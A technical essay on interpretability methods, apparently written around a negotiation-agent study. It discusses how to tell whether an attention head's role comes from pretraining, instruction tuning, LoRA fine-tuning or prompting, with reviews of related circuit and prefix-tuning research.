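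Even a change in attention can be hard to see in a plot of attention weights. If there are only two tokens and the score of "sell" is 6 higher than the other's, its weight is 0.998. If training reduces the lead to 4, the weight is still 0.982, and the two plots look the same. Comparing the scores before the softmax would reveal the difference.

A claim that nothing changed also needs a number. If the head's share of attention on the verbs were 0.01 higher in the fine-tuned model, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.03, the interval would rule out an increase of more than 0.03. Two heat maps that look alike rule out only changes large enough to see, and only on the text shown.

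AgreeMate's use of LoRA limited these changes in some ways. The embeddings and MLP weights stayed frozen, so training could alter the inputs to L1H3 only through the heads in the first layer. But LoRA did not confine the QK matrix to small changes. If $\Delta_Q$ and $\Delta_K$ are the changes to the head's query and key weights, the QK matrix changes by

$$\Delta_{QK}=\Delta_Q W_K^{\top}+(W_Q+\Delta_Q)\,\Delta_K^{\top}$$

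With a LoRA rank of 32, each of the two terms has a rank of at most 32, so their sum has a rank of at most 64. The QK matrix has a rank of at most 128, because each query has 128 entries. LoRA could therefore have changed the matrix in up to 64 independent directions, half the matrix's maximum of 128.

L1H3 shares its keys and values with L1H4 and L1H5, so its attention will also change if training alters the keys in a way that helps one of those heads. If the attention of L1H3 changes while that of the other two stays the same, the most likely cause is a change in its own query weights, since new keys or new inputs would normally affect all three. Head 14 in layer 2, which attended to "sell" more strongly in the buyer than in the seller, shares its keys with heads 12 and 13, so plotting those two would have been an easy first check on the cause.

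### What AgreeMate's comparison can show

The training setup made L1H3 likely to change little, because Chatterjee and colleagues gave the lower layers lower learning rates. They do not say how much lower, but if each layer's rate was 90 percent of the rate of the layer above, layer 1's rate would have been about 6 percent of the top layer's. The training data may also have contained few verbs of sale or payment. L1H3 might therefore have stayed the same even if bargaining data can reshape such heads when all layers learn at the same rate. Repeating the fine-tuning with a uniform rate would test this.

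The agents began as an instruct model, so even a perfect comparison between that model and the buyer could not show whether L1H3 got its role in pretraining or in instruction training, which may well have included text about buying and selling. To find out, the researcher needs Meta's base version of the same model.

The difference in head 14 could be a chance difference between two training runs. To attribute it to the buyer's role, the researchers have to train several buyers and several sellers. With five of each, there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten models are labeled buyers. If the head attended to "sell" more strongly in every buyer than in every seller, the p-value would be 1/252, or about 0.004. With three of each, it would be 1/20. These should all be new runs, because the researchers noticed the head in the original pair.

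Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, used a version of this baseline that requires fewer resources. To see whether instruction training had changed the attention of LLaMA, an early Meta model, they measured how much it differed from that of two instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna, on sentences from science articles. Their reference was the difference between two releases of the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, which shared their training data and differed only in small details, such as the separators between turns.

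Of the four tuned models, only the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna differed from LLaMA by more than a minor change in the training recipe can produce. However, Gao and colleagues averaged the attention of all heads in a layer, which could easily have hidden a large change in one head. Testing L1H3 would require making the same comparison head by head.

### The same circuit before and after arithmetic training

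In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) made a much more thorough comparison on a different task, studying how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, then has to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14 percent of the time.

Prakash and colleagues compared the original model with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was trained on conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic. Goat's developers used LoRA, while Prakash and colleagues trained FLoat on the same data without LoRA. Both arithmetic models were clearly better than the original at the box task, although their training data didn't mention boxes.

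To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the direct route from one head to another or to the output. They began with the heads that affect the answer directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. This gave 90 heads in Llama-7B, and removing those that contributed little left 72. They then mean-ablated every head outside this circuit, in all four models:

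| Model | Training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Vicuna | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Goat | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 89% |
| FLoat | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 88% |

Random sets with the same number of heads had an accuracy of about zero. The heads that Llama-7B used for the task therefore still accounted for most of the accuracy after fine-tuning. With only the 72 attention heads and the MLPs kept, the arithmetic models were also more accurate than the whole original model, so fine-tuning had improved either these heads or the input they received from the MLPs.

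The heads also kept their functions in the tuned models. One group in Llama-7B passes on the position of the correct object in the list. Prakash and colleagues showed this by taking the group's output from a prompt with a question about the third box and inserting it into a prompt with a question about the first. The model then named the object in the third box of the second prompt. Another group, which they call value fetchers, reads the object itself and writes it to the output.

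When the researchers searched for circuits directly in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each, compared with 72 in Llama. They conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit, but part of the growth comes from the search, which started with 200 candidates for the tuned models instead of 90 and pruned only 25. Of Llama's 72 heads, 54 reappeared in the same group in Goat.

Their appendix gives another reason for doubt. When they ran Goat's larger circuit in the untuned Llama-7B, accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for Llama's own circuit. So at least some of the extra heads could already help with the task before fine-tuning, when the heads outside the circuit were ablated.

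### Patching between models

To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They gave the same prompt to the original and the tuned model, saved a group's output in the tuned model, and inserted it into the original. If the original then does as well as the tuned model, that output is enough to explain the improvement.

Inserting the output of the value fetchers raised Llama-7B to the level of the arithmetic models. Inserting the output of one of the groups that pass on positions also helped considerably, but less. This might not have worked, because fine-tuning could have changed how the models encode the same information. The method depends on the two models sharing a starting point. A vector from an 8-billion-parameter Llama would have no meaning in the 3-billion-parameter model, and would also be the wrong length.

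Cross-model patching shows where in the network the improvement is present, but not which weights produced it. A value fetcher in Goat may write a better answer because its OV matrix changed, because it attends more accurately, or because earlier heads sent it clearer position information. Its output contains the effects of all three.

Patching only the attention weights is more specific. The original model then attends like the tuned one but still writes with its own values and output matrix. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, did both kinds of patching in GPT-2 small. For one head in a version they had deliberately trained to give wrong answers, inserting its attention weights into the original model made the right answer less likely, but inserting its whole output made the right answer more likely. Comparing only attention would have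 led to the wrong conclusion about the head's overall effect.

### A head with the same attention and a larger contribution

Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on correct examples of two tasks that other researchers had already analysed. In the first, the model completes the sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. Before fine-tuning, the model scored the right name 3.55 higher than the repeated name. After three passes through 6,360 such sentences, the difference was 11.56.

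Much of this gain came from heads that already had a role in the task. After fine-tuning, L9H9, which copies the right name to the output, attended much less to the repeated name, so its attention had changed as well as its contribution. Inserting the tuned attention patterns into the original model made the circuit's heads perform better. The circuit also gained a few heads that did the same jobs as existing ones. One of them, L10H10, had been a backup head, and its direct contribution grew from 0.4 to 1.8.

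The second task is the closest published parallel to the problem with L1H3. GPT-2 reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1717 to the year 17" and has to continue with a later year. L9H1 attends from the end of the sentence to the last two digits of the starting year. After fine-tuning, its attention pattern was very similar and its output still favoured the same year, but the average strength with which that output pointed towards the year more than doubled, from 17.31 to 36.72. A researcher who looked only at the attention would have concluded that fine-tuning had not affected L9H1.

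Chhabra and colleagues judged the similarity of the attention patterns only by eye, and the rise in the head's contribution could come from its OV matrix or from changes in earlier layers. They also seem to have trained all the weights, including the output matrix used to measure the contribution, so changes to that matrix may account for some of the rise. However, a slight change to the output matrix over three training passes is unlikely to explain a doubling.

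Fine-tuning doesn't always strengthen what a head already does. When the researchers trained GPT-2 to answer with the wrong, repeated name, L9H9 began after only five passes to raise that name's score and lower the right one's. Training on correct examples afterwards restored the original behaviour. How a head changes depends on what the model is trained to do, and AgreeMate's data may have required very little change in how the model handles "sell" and "pay".

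### Heads that appear after reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Thinking Sparks!*, reporting that training language models to reason through mathematical problems creates new specialised heads. They compared circuits in several models before and after such training, using a variant of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between two runs. Each circuit consists of the highest-scoring connections. They call a head emergent if it is in the tuned model's circuit but not in the original's.

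In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on worked solutions, and a circuit was extracted every 100 steps. Many emergent heads appeared, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most remained to the end. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, fewer heads appeared, and many dropped out as the reward rose and fell. In a small Llama-3.2 model, related to the one in AgreeMate, the emergent heads were in the early and middle layers.

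The definition of emergence makes these results hard to compare with the others. A head just below the cutoff before training and just above it afterwards counts as emergent, even if it changed very little. L10H10 in GPT-2 would also count if the cutoff were between 0.4 and 1.8, but Chhabra and colleagues describe it as an existing backup head that took on a regular role.

The prompts also differed, because Park and colleagues used the opening of each model's own kind of answer as its normal text and the other model's opening as its altered text. A reasoning model might begin with "Okay, so I have this problem", and the original with a more direct first step. Some heads may have entered the circuit because the model was processing a different style of text, and might have been just as active in the original model given the same text. Running both models on both openings would separate the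 effect of the text from that of the training.

Ablation gave mixed support. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the answers of a larger reasoning model, removing five to ten emergent heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, a difference of one problem out of 30. Removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the score to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing the emergent heads raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 percent.

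The three studies also trained their models for different things:

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Arithmetic or conversations | Contents of boxes | Accuracy with the original circuit, and after patching between models |
| Chhabra and colleagues | The tested task | Names and years | Each head's contribution to the answer |
| Park and colleagues | Long solutions, or rewards for correct answers | Competition mathematics | Whether a head enters the selected circuit |

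Llama-7B could already name the object in a box fairly well before fine-tuning, and the answer takes one token. Solving a competition problem takes hundreds of tokens, and reasoning training changes how the model writes them, so new heads are more plausible there, even if the definition exaggerates their number. Bargaining is somewhere in between because AgreeMate's training data included written-out reasoning, but each reply is short and the untuned model can already haggle.

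### When behaviour stops depending on attention

A head can also keep its attention pattern while the rest of the model stops relying on it. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) found signs of this when comparing base and instruct models. The models classified words such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving, and each test word appeared four times, with other words in between. Ren and Wang measured priming as the increase in the model's preference for the right answer, in log-probability, from the first appearance to the last.

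All seven base models showed strong priming, between 5.04 and 6.89. Priming was weaker in the eight instruct models, and in two of them the preference for the right answer fell. Most models of both kinds attended to earlier occurrences of the word more than uniform attention would predict. But more attention went with more priming only in the base models. In the instruct models, the correlation was always below 0.12 in absolute value and not significant.

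Ren and Wang then removed the ten heads whose attention to earlier occurrences best predicted priming, and compared this with removing ten random heads:

| Model | Priming, full model | Ten selected heads removed | Ten random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.89 | 2.62 | 6.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 2.05 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 5.52 | 1.84 | 5.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 2.31 | 2.14 | 2.25 |

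They conclude that both kinds of model retrieve the earlier word, but that later processing in the instruct models prevents it from having much effect. This may be right, but the ablation is weaker evidence than it looks. If they ranked the heads separately in each model, the ten heads they removed from an instruct model were the top-ranked heads in a model where attention predicted almost nothing, so removing them was unlikely to have a large effect. Removing the same ten heads from the instruct model as from the base model would be a better test. Also, only the instruct models received the words inside a chat template.

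If the conclusion holds, it matters for AgreeMate because its agents began as an instruct model. L1H3 might attend to "sell" as it did in the base model, even though instruction training had already weakened the link between that attention and the model's output. The base and instruct versions would then have similar heat maps, and only intervening in both could show the difference.

### Assigning a head's role to a stage of training

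To find out where L1H3 got its role, a researcher would compare several versions of the same model on the same texts:

1. Measure the head in Meta's base model, the instruct model and several independently fine-tuned buyers and sellers. Give every model identical tokens, without a chat template.
2. Use the same numerical precision for all of them. AgreeMate compressed the weights to 4 bits for training, and compression alone can shift attention slightly.
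3. For each model, record the scores before the softmax, the value-weighted attention share and the effect of patching the head between matched sentences.
4. Where two models differ, swap parts of the head between them to find out which weights are responsible.
5. Repeat the measurements at saved checkpoints to find out when the change happened.

Comparing the head by its number is valid here because all these models come from the same base model. If training moved a role from L1H3 to another head in the same layer, the comparison would not show the change, so the researcher should also measure the layer's other heads.

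#### Swapping weights between models

Swapping weights is easy after LoRA, because the original weights are still there and the researcher only has to switch parts of the learned change on or off. Starting from the untuned instruct model, each swap transfers a different part of what fine-tuning did:

| Taken from the tuned model | What it carries over |
|---|---|
| L1H3's query and key weights | The change in its QK matrix |
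| L1H3's value and output weights | The change in its OV matrix |
| All of layer 0 | The change in its inputs |
| L1H3's attention weights on each text | Any change in attention, whatever its cause |
| L1H3's output on each text | All changes in the head and its inputs together |

The query weights for L1H3 produce entries 384 to 511 of layer 1's full query vector, so the researcher can swap these weights without affecting any other head. The key and value weights also serve L1H4 and L1H5. To keep those heads unchanged, the researcher can compute the keys and values with both the original and the tuned weights, and give the tuned versions only to L1H3.

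Suppose L1H3's attention share for negotiation verbs is 0.20 in the instruct model and 0.30 in the buyer. If the tuned query and key weights alone raise it to 0.29, almost all of the change comes from the QK matrix. If they raise it only to 0.21, while the tuned first layer alone raises it to 0.28, most of the change comes from the head's inputs. The separate effects may not add up to the whole difference, because the new QK matrix may affect the share only with the new inputs.

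These swaps do not show whether later layers use the head differently. To test this, the researcher can remove L1H3 from both models and compare the effect on the price. If the head's output is nearly the same in both models but removing it changes the price only in the buyer, the change must be in the later layers.

#### Models that start from random weights

Random weights can provide two controls. An untrained copy of the architecture shows how high the best of 672 heads can score without learning, for example because of how the verbs are spaced in the texts. A model trained from random weights on the task alone shows what the task data can produce without pretraining.

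*Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024) used the second kind of control. GPT-2 had to read a cue and some numbers and then choose left or right. Lin fine-tuned the pretrained model and also trained a copy from random weights. The copy needed about ten times as many examples to reach the same accuracy. Lin then removed the heads one at a time.

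In the fine-tuned model, the most important heads were mainly in later layers, and their attention patterns did not look specific to the task. In the model trained from scratch, only heads in the first layer mattered much, and these attended to the numbers. Heads in an early layer can therefore learn to attend to task-relevant tokens from task data alone, but the fine-tuned model solved the same task differently. Lin suggests that the fine-tuned model's important heads got their patterns in pretraining. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing the fine-tuned model with the one trained from scratch, not with GPT-2 before fine-tuning.

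For AgreeMate, training a three-billion-parameter model from scratch on 12,000 dialogues would be pointless, but training a small model on them could show whether any head learns to attend to negotiation verbs from this data alone. If none does, that would support the view that L1H3's attention to these verbs began before fine-tuning.

#### Checkpoints

Checkpoints show when a head's behaviour first appeared. Anyone who fine-tunes a model can save checkpoints during training, as Park and colleagues did, but pretraining checkpoints are harder to get. Meta released only the finished Llama-3.2 models. The developers of the Pythia models published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, so one could look for a similar head in those models, but its history might not match that of L1H3.

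Instruction training usually has several stages. Ren and Wang note that they cannot tell whether supervised examples or preference training weakened priming in their instruct models, because they would need checkpoints from between the two stages. Likewise, if L1H3 differed between Meta's base and instruct models, comparing only those two models would not show which stage changed it.

#### Reading the results

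The combination of results would point to one of these origins:

| Base model | Instruct model | Fine-tuned runs | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Strong | Pretraining |
| Weak | Strong | Strong | Instruction training |
| Weak | Weak | Strong in nearly all | Fine-tuning |
| Weak | Weak | Strong in one | Chance differences between runs |
| Strong | Strong | Weak in nearly all | Pretraining, with fine-tuning weakening the role |

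The researcher should fill in the table separately for attention, output and effect on the price, because the answers may differ. L9H1 in GPT-2 would be marked "strong" in every attention column, but its contribution grew substantially during fine-tuning.

L1H3's attention seems most likely to come from pretraining. GPT-2, which had no instruction training, has a second-layer head that groups related words, and the base models Yang and colleagues tested already had most of their lexical task heads. There is much less basis for guessing what L1H3 writes or how later layers use its output, since AgreeMate measured neither.

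## Separating the effect of the prompt from the effect of training

Chatterjee and colleagues partly credit prompt engineering for L1H3. Comparing checkpoints or swapping weights cannot test this, because a prompt doesn't change any weights. It affects a head only by adding text to the model's input. For the first two layers, the attention formula shows fairly precisely what effects that text can have.

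### What a prompt can change in the first layer

Suppose we run a Llama model on the charger dialogue twice, once on its own and once after a page of bargaining instructions. At the input to the first layer, each dialogue token's residual stream holds only its embedding, which is the same in both runs. Position affects the attention score between two tokens only through the distance between them. Adding the instructions moves the whole dialogue later without changing the distances within it, so every first-layer score between two dialogue tokens stays the same.

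Only the softmax changes, because its sum now includes the prompt's tokens. If reading token $i$ gives the prompt a total share of $p_i$, its weight on dialogue token $j$ becomes

$$a'_{ij}=(1-p_i)\,a_{ij}$$

Suppose that without a prompt, a head's attention from a price is 0.30 on "sell" and 0.05 on "port". If a prompt takes up 60 percent of the attention, those weights fall to 0.12 and 0.02. "Sell" still gets six times as much attention as "port", but both look paler on a heat map. A reader comparing the plots by eye might wrongly conclude that the prompt had weakened the head's preference for verbs.

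(The start-of-text marker complicates this slightly. It stays at the very front, so the prompt increases its distance from the dialogue and changes its score. This alters the common factor for each row, but not the ratios between the dialogue's own words.)

The factor differs between reading tokens, so the ratio between two words' average weights can change even when the ratios within each row stay the same. Suppose a second token gives "sell" 0.05 and "port" 0.30, the reverse of the first. Without a prompt, each word receives 0.35 in total. If adding the prompt reduces the first token's weights on these words by 60 percent and the second's by 10 percent, the totals become 0.165 for "sell" and 0.29 for "port". To avoid this, the researcher can rescale each row's weights on the dialogue to add up to 1 before averaging.

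The exact result depends on the position encoding and on whether the instructions come before or after the dialogue. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, so moving the dialogue changes its queries and keys. If the instructions come after the dialogue, the causal mask prevents them from changing attention within the dialogue in any layer.

### The result for prefix-tuning

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived the same scaling for prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021). Prefix-tuning keeps the model's weights frozen and trains a few vectors placed before the text at every attention layer. These vectors need not correspond to any word. Prefixes can have every effect that ordinary prompts can, and others besides, so any limit on what a prefix can do also applies to prompts.

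For a prefix of one vector $s$, the head's output at token $i$ is

$$h'_i=(1-p_i)\,h_i+p_i\,f(s)$$

Here $h_i$ is the output without the prefix, and $f(s)$ is the vector the head writes from the prefix. The text determines how much of $f(s)$ the head adds, but not the direction of $f(s)$. A longer prefix lets the head add a mixture of several such vectors. Fine-tuning has no such restriction, because it can change the query and key weights and therefore the ratios.

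The paper gives this result as a short derivation, separate from its numbered theorems, which concern how many different outputs a single learned vector can produce. The result applies to one attention layer at a time and assumes that the layer's inputs from the text stay the same. With an ordinary prompt, only the first layer is certain to meet that condition. Petrov and colleagues also checked the first layer of LLaMA and found that a prefix left the relative attention over the text unchanged.

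A toy transformer with one layer and one head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91 percent accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, but prefix-tuning never produced a correct answer. The original head attended to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

A prefix worked well when the model already had the skill. Another one-layer model learned four tasks in pretraining: sorting in ascending or descending order, and adding one or two to every number. Nothing in the input told it which task to perform, so it was right about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90 and 98 percent. For the same input tokens, the prefix did not change the ratios between each head's attention weights on those tokens, so a prompt can change what a model does without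 changing the relative attention shown on a heat map.

In a deeper model with the same pretraining, a prefix reached 93 percent accuracy on a task that combined two known skills, sorting and then adding one. It reached only 1 percent on a new task, replacing each number with how often it occurs. LoRA with the same number of trained parameters reached 92 percent on the new task in a four-layer model. Petrov and colleagues see this as evidence that prefixes are less expressive than changes to the weights. But they applied LoRA only to the MLPs, so the QK matrices were frozen in both cases, and the prefix must have failed for some reason other than being unable to change them.

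*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion from Bayesian theory. It treats a prompt as evidence that conditions a pretrained predictor, and argues that this limits what prompting can do in ways that, in some cases, only tuning the weights can overcome.

### What a prompt can change in the second layer

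The first layer's heads write information from the prompt into the residual stream at the dialogue tokens. They also write less from the dialogue itself, because some of their attention now goes to the prompt. The second layer therefore computes different queries and keys, so its attention ratios can change.

Petrov and colleagues worked out how, for a simplified model without MLPs, normalisation or the direct path that carries the embeddings past the heads. Let $t_i$ be what the first layer writes at token $i$ without a prefix, $\mu$ the vector it writes from the prefix, and $\alpha_i$ the share of attention the prefix takes there. Up to the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the second layer's score from token $i$ to token $j$ is

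$$(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_iW_{QK}t_j^{\top}+\alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu W_{QK}t_j^{\top}+(1-\alpha_i)\alpha_j\,t_iW_{QK}\mu^{\top}+\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu W_{QK}\mu^{\top}$$

The first term is the original score, scaled down. The second measures how well the word at $j$ matches a query made from the prompt. If bargaining instructions put something about trade into $\mu$, this term could raise the scores of "sell" and "offer" for every reading token. The third term favours words at positions that took in a lot from the prompt, if the reading token's query matches what they took in. None of the new terms depends on the content of both words at once. Fine-tuning can change $W_{QK}$ itself, and so change which pairs of words match.

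L1H3 is in the second layer, so a bargaining prompt could strengthen its preference for negotiation verbs, but only through the outputs of the first layer's 24 heads and MLP. A modest change in scores would be enough. If the score of "sell" rose by 0.7 relative to that of "port", the ratio between their weights would double, from 6 to about 12.

In the first layer, the dialogue tokens attend to the embeddings of the prompt's individual words, before the model has combined them into phrases. Word order can therefore affect L1H3's attention within the dialogue only through each word's distance from the dialogue tokens. "Do not accept less than the target price" should have nearly the same effect as the same words in random order. If L1H3 responds to the prompt at all, it probably responds to the prompt's vocabulary rather than to its instructions.

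### Pattern changes in deep models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, argue that Petrov and colleagues' explanation does not apply to large models. They agree that prefix-tuning performs poorly on such models. After training on one example of each answer category, LLaMA2-7B-Chat correctly answered 21 percent of a set of questions about dates with prefix-tuning and 67 percent with LoRA. But they found that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably, so an inability to change those patterns could not explain the poor performance.

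They plotted attention in the last layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for two texts, a Reddit comment and a customer query to a bank. Before plotting, they removed the weights on the prefix and rescaled the rest. This cancels the common factor in each row, so the differences they saw must be changes in the ratios between the remaining weights. However, two texts are a small sample, and they judged the plots by eye.

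Wang and colleagues compared the vectors in layer 18 of the Qwen model with and without a prefix, using a similarity score that is 1 when the two sets of vectors have the same structure. The score was 0.88 for a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.82 for 32 and 0.80 for 64, compared with 0.998 after LoRA. They treat this as a close approximation of the change in attention patterns, but the score doesn't measure those patterns directly. A prefix also adds its own vector to each head's output, and a longer prefix usually takes more attention and so adds more. The similarity could therefore fall even if the ratios of attention among the input tokens stayed the same.

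Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between the total attention weight on the text, the ratios of the weights within the text, and the depth of the layer. In the first layer, a prefix changes only the total. By the last layer, the residual streams have passed through many layers, each with its own prefix, so the ratios can change too. Petrov and colleagues' formula already allows the ratios to change in the second layer.

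Researchers still dispute why prefix-tuning performs badly. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a trade-off within the softmax. In their account, a long prefix takes so much attention that the model attends too little to the input, while a short prefix has little influence on a long input. This is plausible, but the toy experiments and two pairs of heat maps are not enough to establish it.

Neither paper measured how much a prefix changes the ratios in the second layer of a large model, which is the measurement needed for L1H3. Learned prefixes are also less constrained than written instructions, so the changes in Wang and colleagues' plots may be larger than any a bargaining prompt would cause.

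### Instructions and examples

A prompt can convey a task through instructions or examples, and the two may work through different heads. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on up to 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each head, they averaged its output over prompts that convey the task, inserted the average into a prompt that does not, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They did this separately for instructions and examples, and selected the 20 heads with the largest effects for each.

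In both the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B, the model family AgreeMate used, the two sets share 7 heads. In both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they share 4. Two random sets of 20 from the smaller model's 672 heads would share 0.6 on average, so the overlap is larger than chance but still small. The cutoff probably makes it look smaller than it is, because a head that ranks 15th for instructions and 25th for examples doesn't count as shared. Yang and colleagues found an overlap of 73 percent, but they selected heads by the words the heads write, not by their effect on the answer.

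The effect of instructions also depended on training. Davidson and colleagues summed the average outputs of the top instruction heads and inserted the sum into prompts with no instructions. This raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent in the best models, and it worked much better in instruct models than in base models. Base models improved when they received the sum from an instruct model, so they could evidently use the information, even though they were worse at producing it from an instruction.

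AgreeMate's agents received instructions with general goals, such as accepting reasonable offers close to the target price. Even if these instructions had no effect on a head, a prompt with sample negotiations might, so the result would apply only to the kind of prompt tested.

### An early comparison of prompts and training

Gao and colleagues varied both the prompt and the training in their 2023 study of LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. They put one of two instructions before each sentence ("Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:") and measured how much the attention within the sentence changed. As a control, they replaced the instruction with five random words.

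The instructions changed attention in all three models more than a minor difference in training recipe did, especially in the shallower layers. In LLaMA, the base model, the change shrank in deeper layers, while in the instruction-tuned models it grew. Random words did not produce this difference between the base and instruction-tuned models. Gao and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning makes the deeper layers more sensitive to instructions, which may help the model produce a suitable answer.

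These models are old, and averaging over all the heads in a layer causes a further problem. If the researchers averaged the weights before rescaling them within the sentence, heads that attended strongly to the instruction would have counted for less. The layer's average pattern could then change even if no single head's ratios did. In the first layer, it could change only in this way, since LLaMA uses the same kind of position encoding as later Llama models. The growth in the deeper layers is harder to explain this way, because it depended on both instruction tuning and meaningful instructions.

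### A design with three models and four prompts

For a single head, a researcher can combine three models with four prompts. The models are Meta's base model, the instruct model and a fine-tuned agent. Each reads the same dialogues, including the listing, in four versions:

- With no prompt, to show what the head does with the dialogue alone.
- After neutral text with the same number of tokens, to control for the attention that any prompt takes and for the greater distance from the start marker.
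- After the negotiation prompt.
- After the same prompt with its words in random order, to separate the effect of its vocabulary from that of its meaning.

Davidson and colleagues used neutral texts, including Wikipedia passages, that matched their instructions in length and in how probable the model found them. An instruct model may also respond to any instruction, so it helps to add a second neutral prompt that asks for something unrelated, such as a translation. Several neutral texts and several random orders are better than one of each.

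A good measure is the gap between the average pre-softmax attention scores of negotiation verbs and matched ordinary verbs, taken from the same reading token. The share of attention that goes to the prompt does not affect this gap. A gap of 1.8 means a typical negotiation verb gets about six times as much attention as an ordinary one. The researcher should report the total attention on the dialogue separately.

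The values in this table are invented, for a head in a middle layer:

| Score gap (invented) | No prompt | Neutral text | Shuffled prompt | Negotiation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Instruct | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The first column shows the effect of training. Most of the gap, 1.0, is already there in the base model. Instruction training adds 0.2, and fine-tuning adds nothing.

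Comparing the negotiation prompt with the neutral text shows the effect of the prompt. In the instruct model, the negotiation prompt raises the gap by 0.3. The shuffled prompt, which has the same vocabulary, raises it by 0.1, so the other 0.2 comes from word order. In the base model, the negotiation prompt raises the gap by only 0.1, all of it from vocabulary.

In the fine-tuned model, the prompt raises the gap by 0.6 instead of 0.3. The extra 0.3 is the interaction between fine-tuning and the prompt, and it appears only when both are present. A researcher would therefore measure a fine-tuning effect of 0.3 on this head with the negotiation prompt and no effect without a prompt. Such an interaction is plausible for AgreeMate because its training examples came with a scenario description and prices, so fine-tuning gave the agents no practice without that kind of context.

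An interaction is harder to measure precisely than a simple difference because it combines four values instead of two. If each value has an independent standard error of 0.05, the standard error is 0.07 for a difference and 0.10 for an interaction. Each value in the fine-tuned row should also be an average over several training runs.

Interactions can also appear or disappear with the choice of measure. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and a prompt raises the gap between their scores from 1 to 2 in one model and from 3 to 4 in another. The gap grows by the same amount in both models, so there is no interaction in the scores. There is one in the attention weights, because the weight on the higher-scoring token rises from 0.73 to 0.88 in the first model but only from 0.95 to 0.98 in the second.

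The researcher can use the first layer to check the code. Within each model, the gap for a first-layer head must be the same in all four columns, apart from rounding. If it isn't, the researcher has probably misaligned the tokens, or the end of the prompt has merged with the start of the dialogue. For L1H3, the last two columns should be nearly equal, because word order can hardly affect that head.

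### AgreeMate's credit to prompt engineering

Chatterjee and colleagues don't say whether every model in the head analysis read the negotiation prompt before the charger dialogue. If every model did, the analysis covers only the last column of such a table. Using one prompt for all models is a sensible way to test fine-tuning, but the prompt's effect can't be estimated if the prompt never varies. A gap of 1.5 in the instruct model could come entirely from training, entirely from the prompt, or from any mixture of the two, and only a run without the prompt can distinguish these possibilities.

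If none of the models read the prompt, it could have contributed only by shaping the dialogue. The fine-tuned agents probably followed their bargaining instructions when they wrote the dialogue, so the prompt may have influenced how often "offer" and "pay" occur in it. Using dialogues between people would remove this influence.

If each agent received instructions for its own role, those instructions could also explain the difference between buyer and seller in head 14 of layer 2. Testing each agent again with the other's instructions would separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of training.

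Chatterjee and colleagues also ran the untuned 3B model with instructions to be aggressive, fair or passive, and these prompts were suitable for a first test. Agreement rates ranged from 64 percent for two passive agents to 85 percent for an aggressive buyer and a fair seller, so the prompts clearly changed how the same weights behaved. As the toy models show, this does not mean that any head's attention pattern changed. To check L1H3, they could have run the charger dialogue through the untuned model after each of these prompts, after neutral text, and with no prompt.
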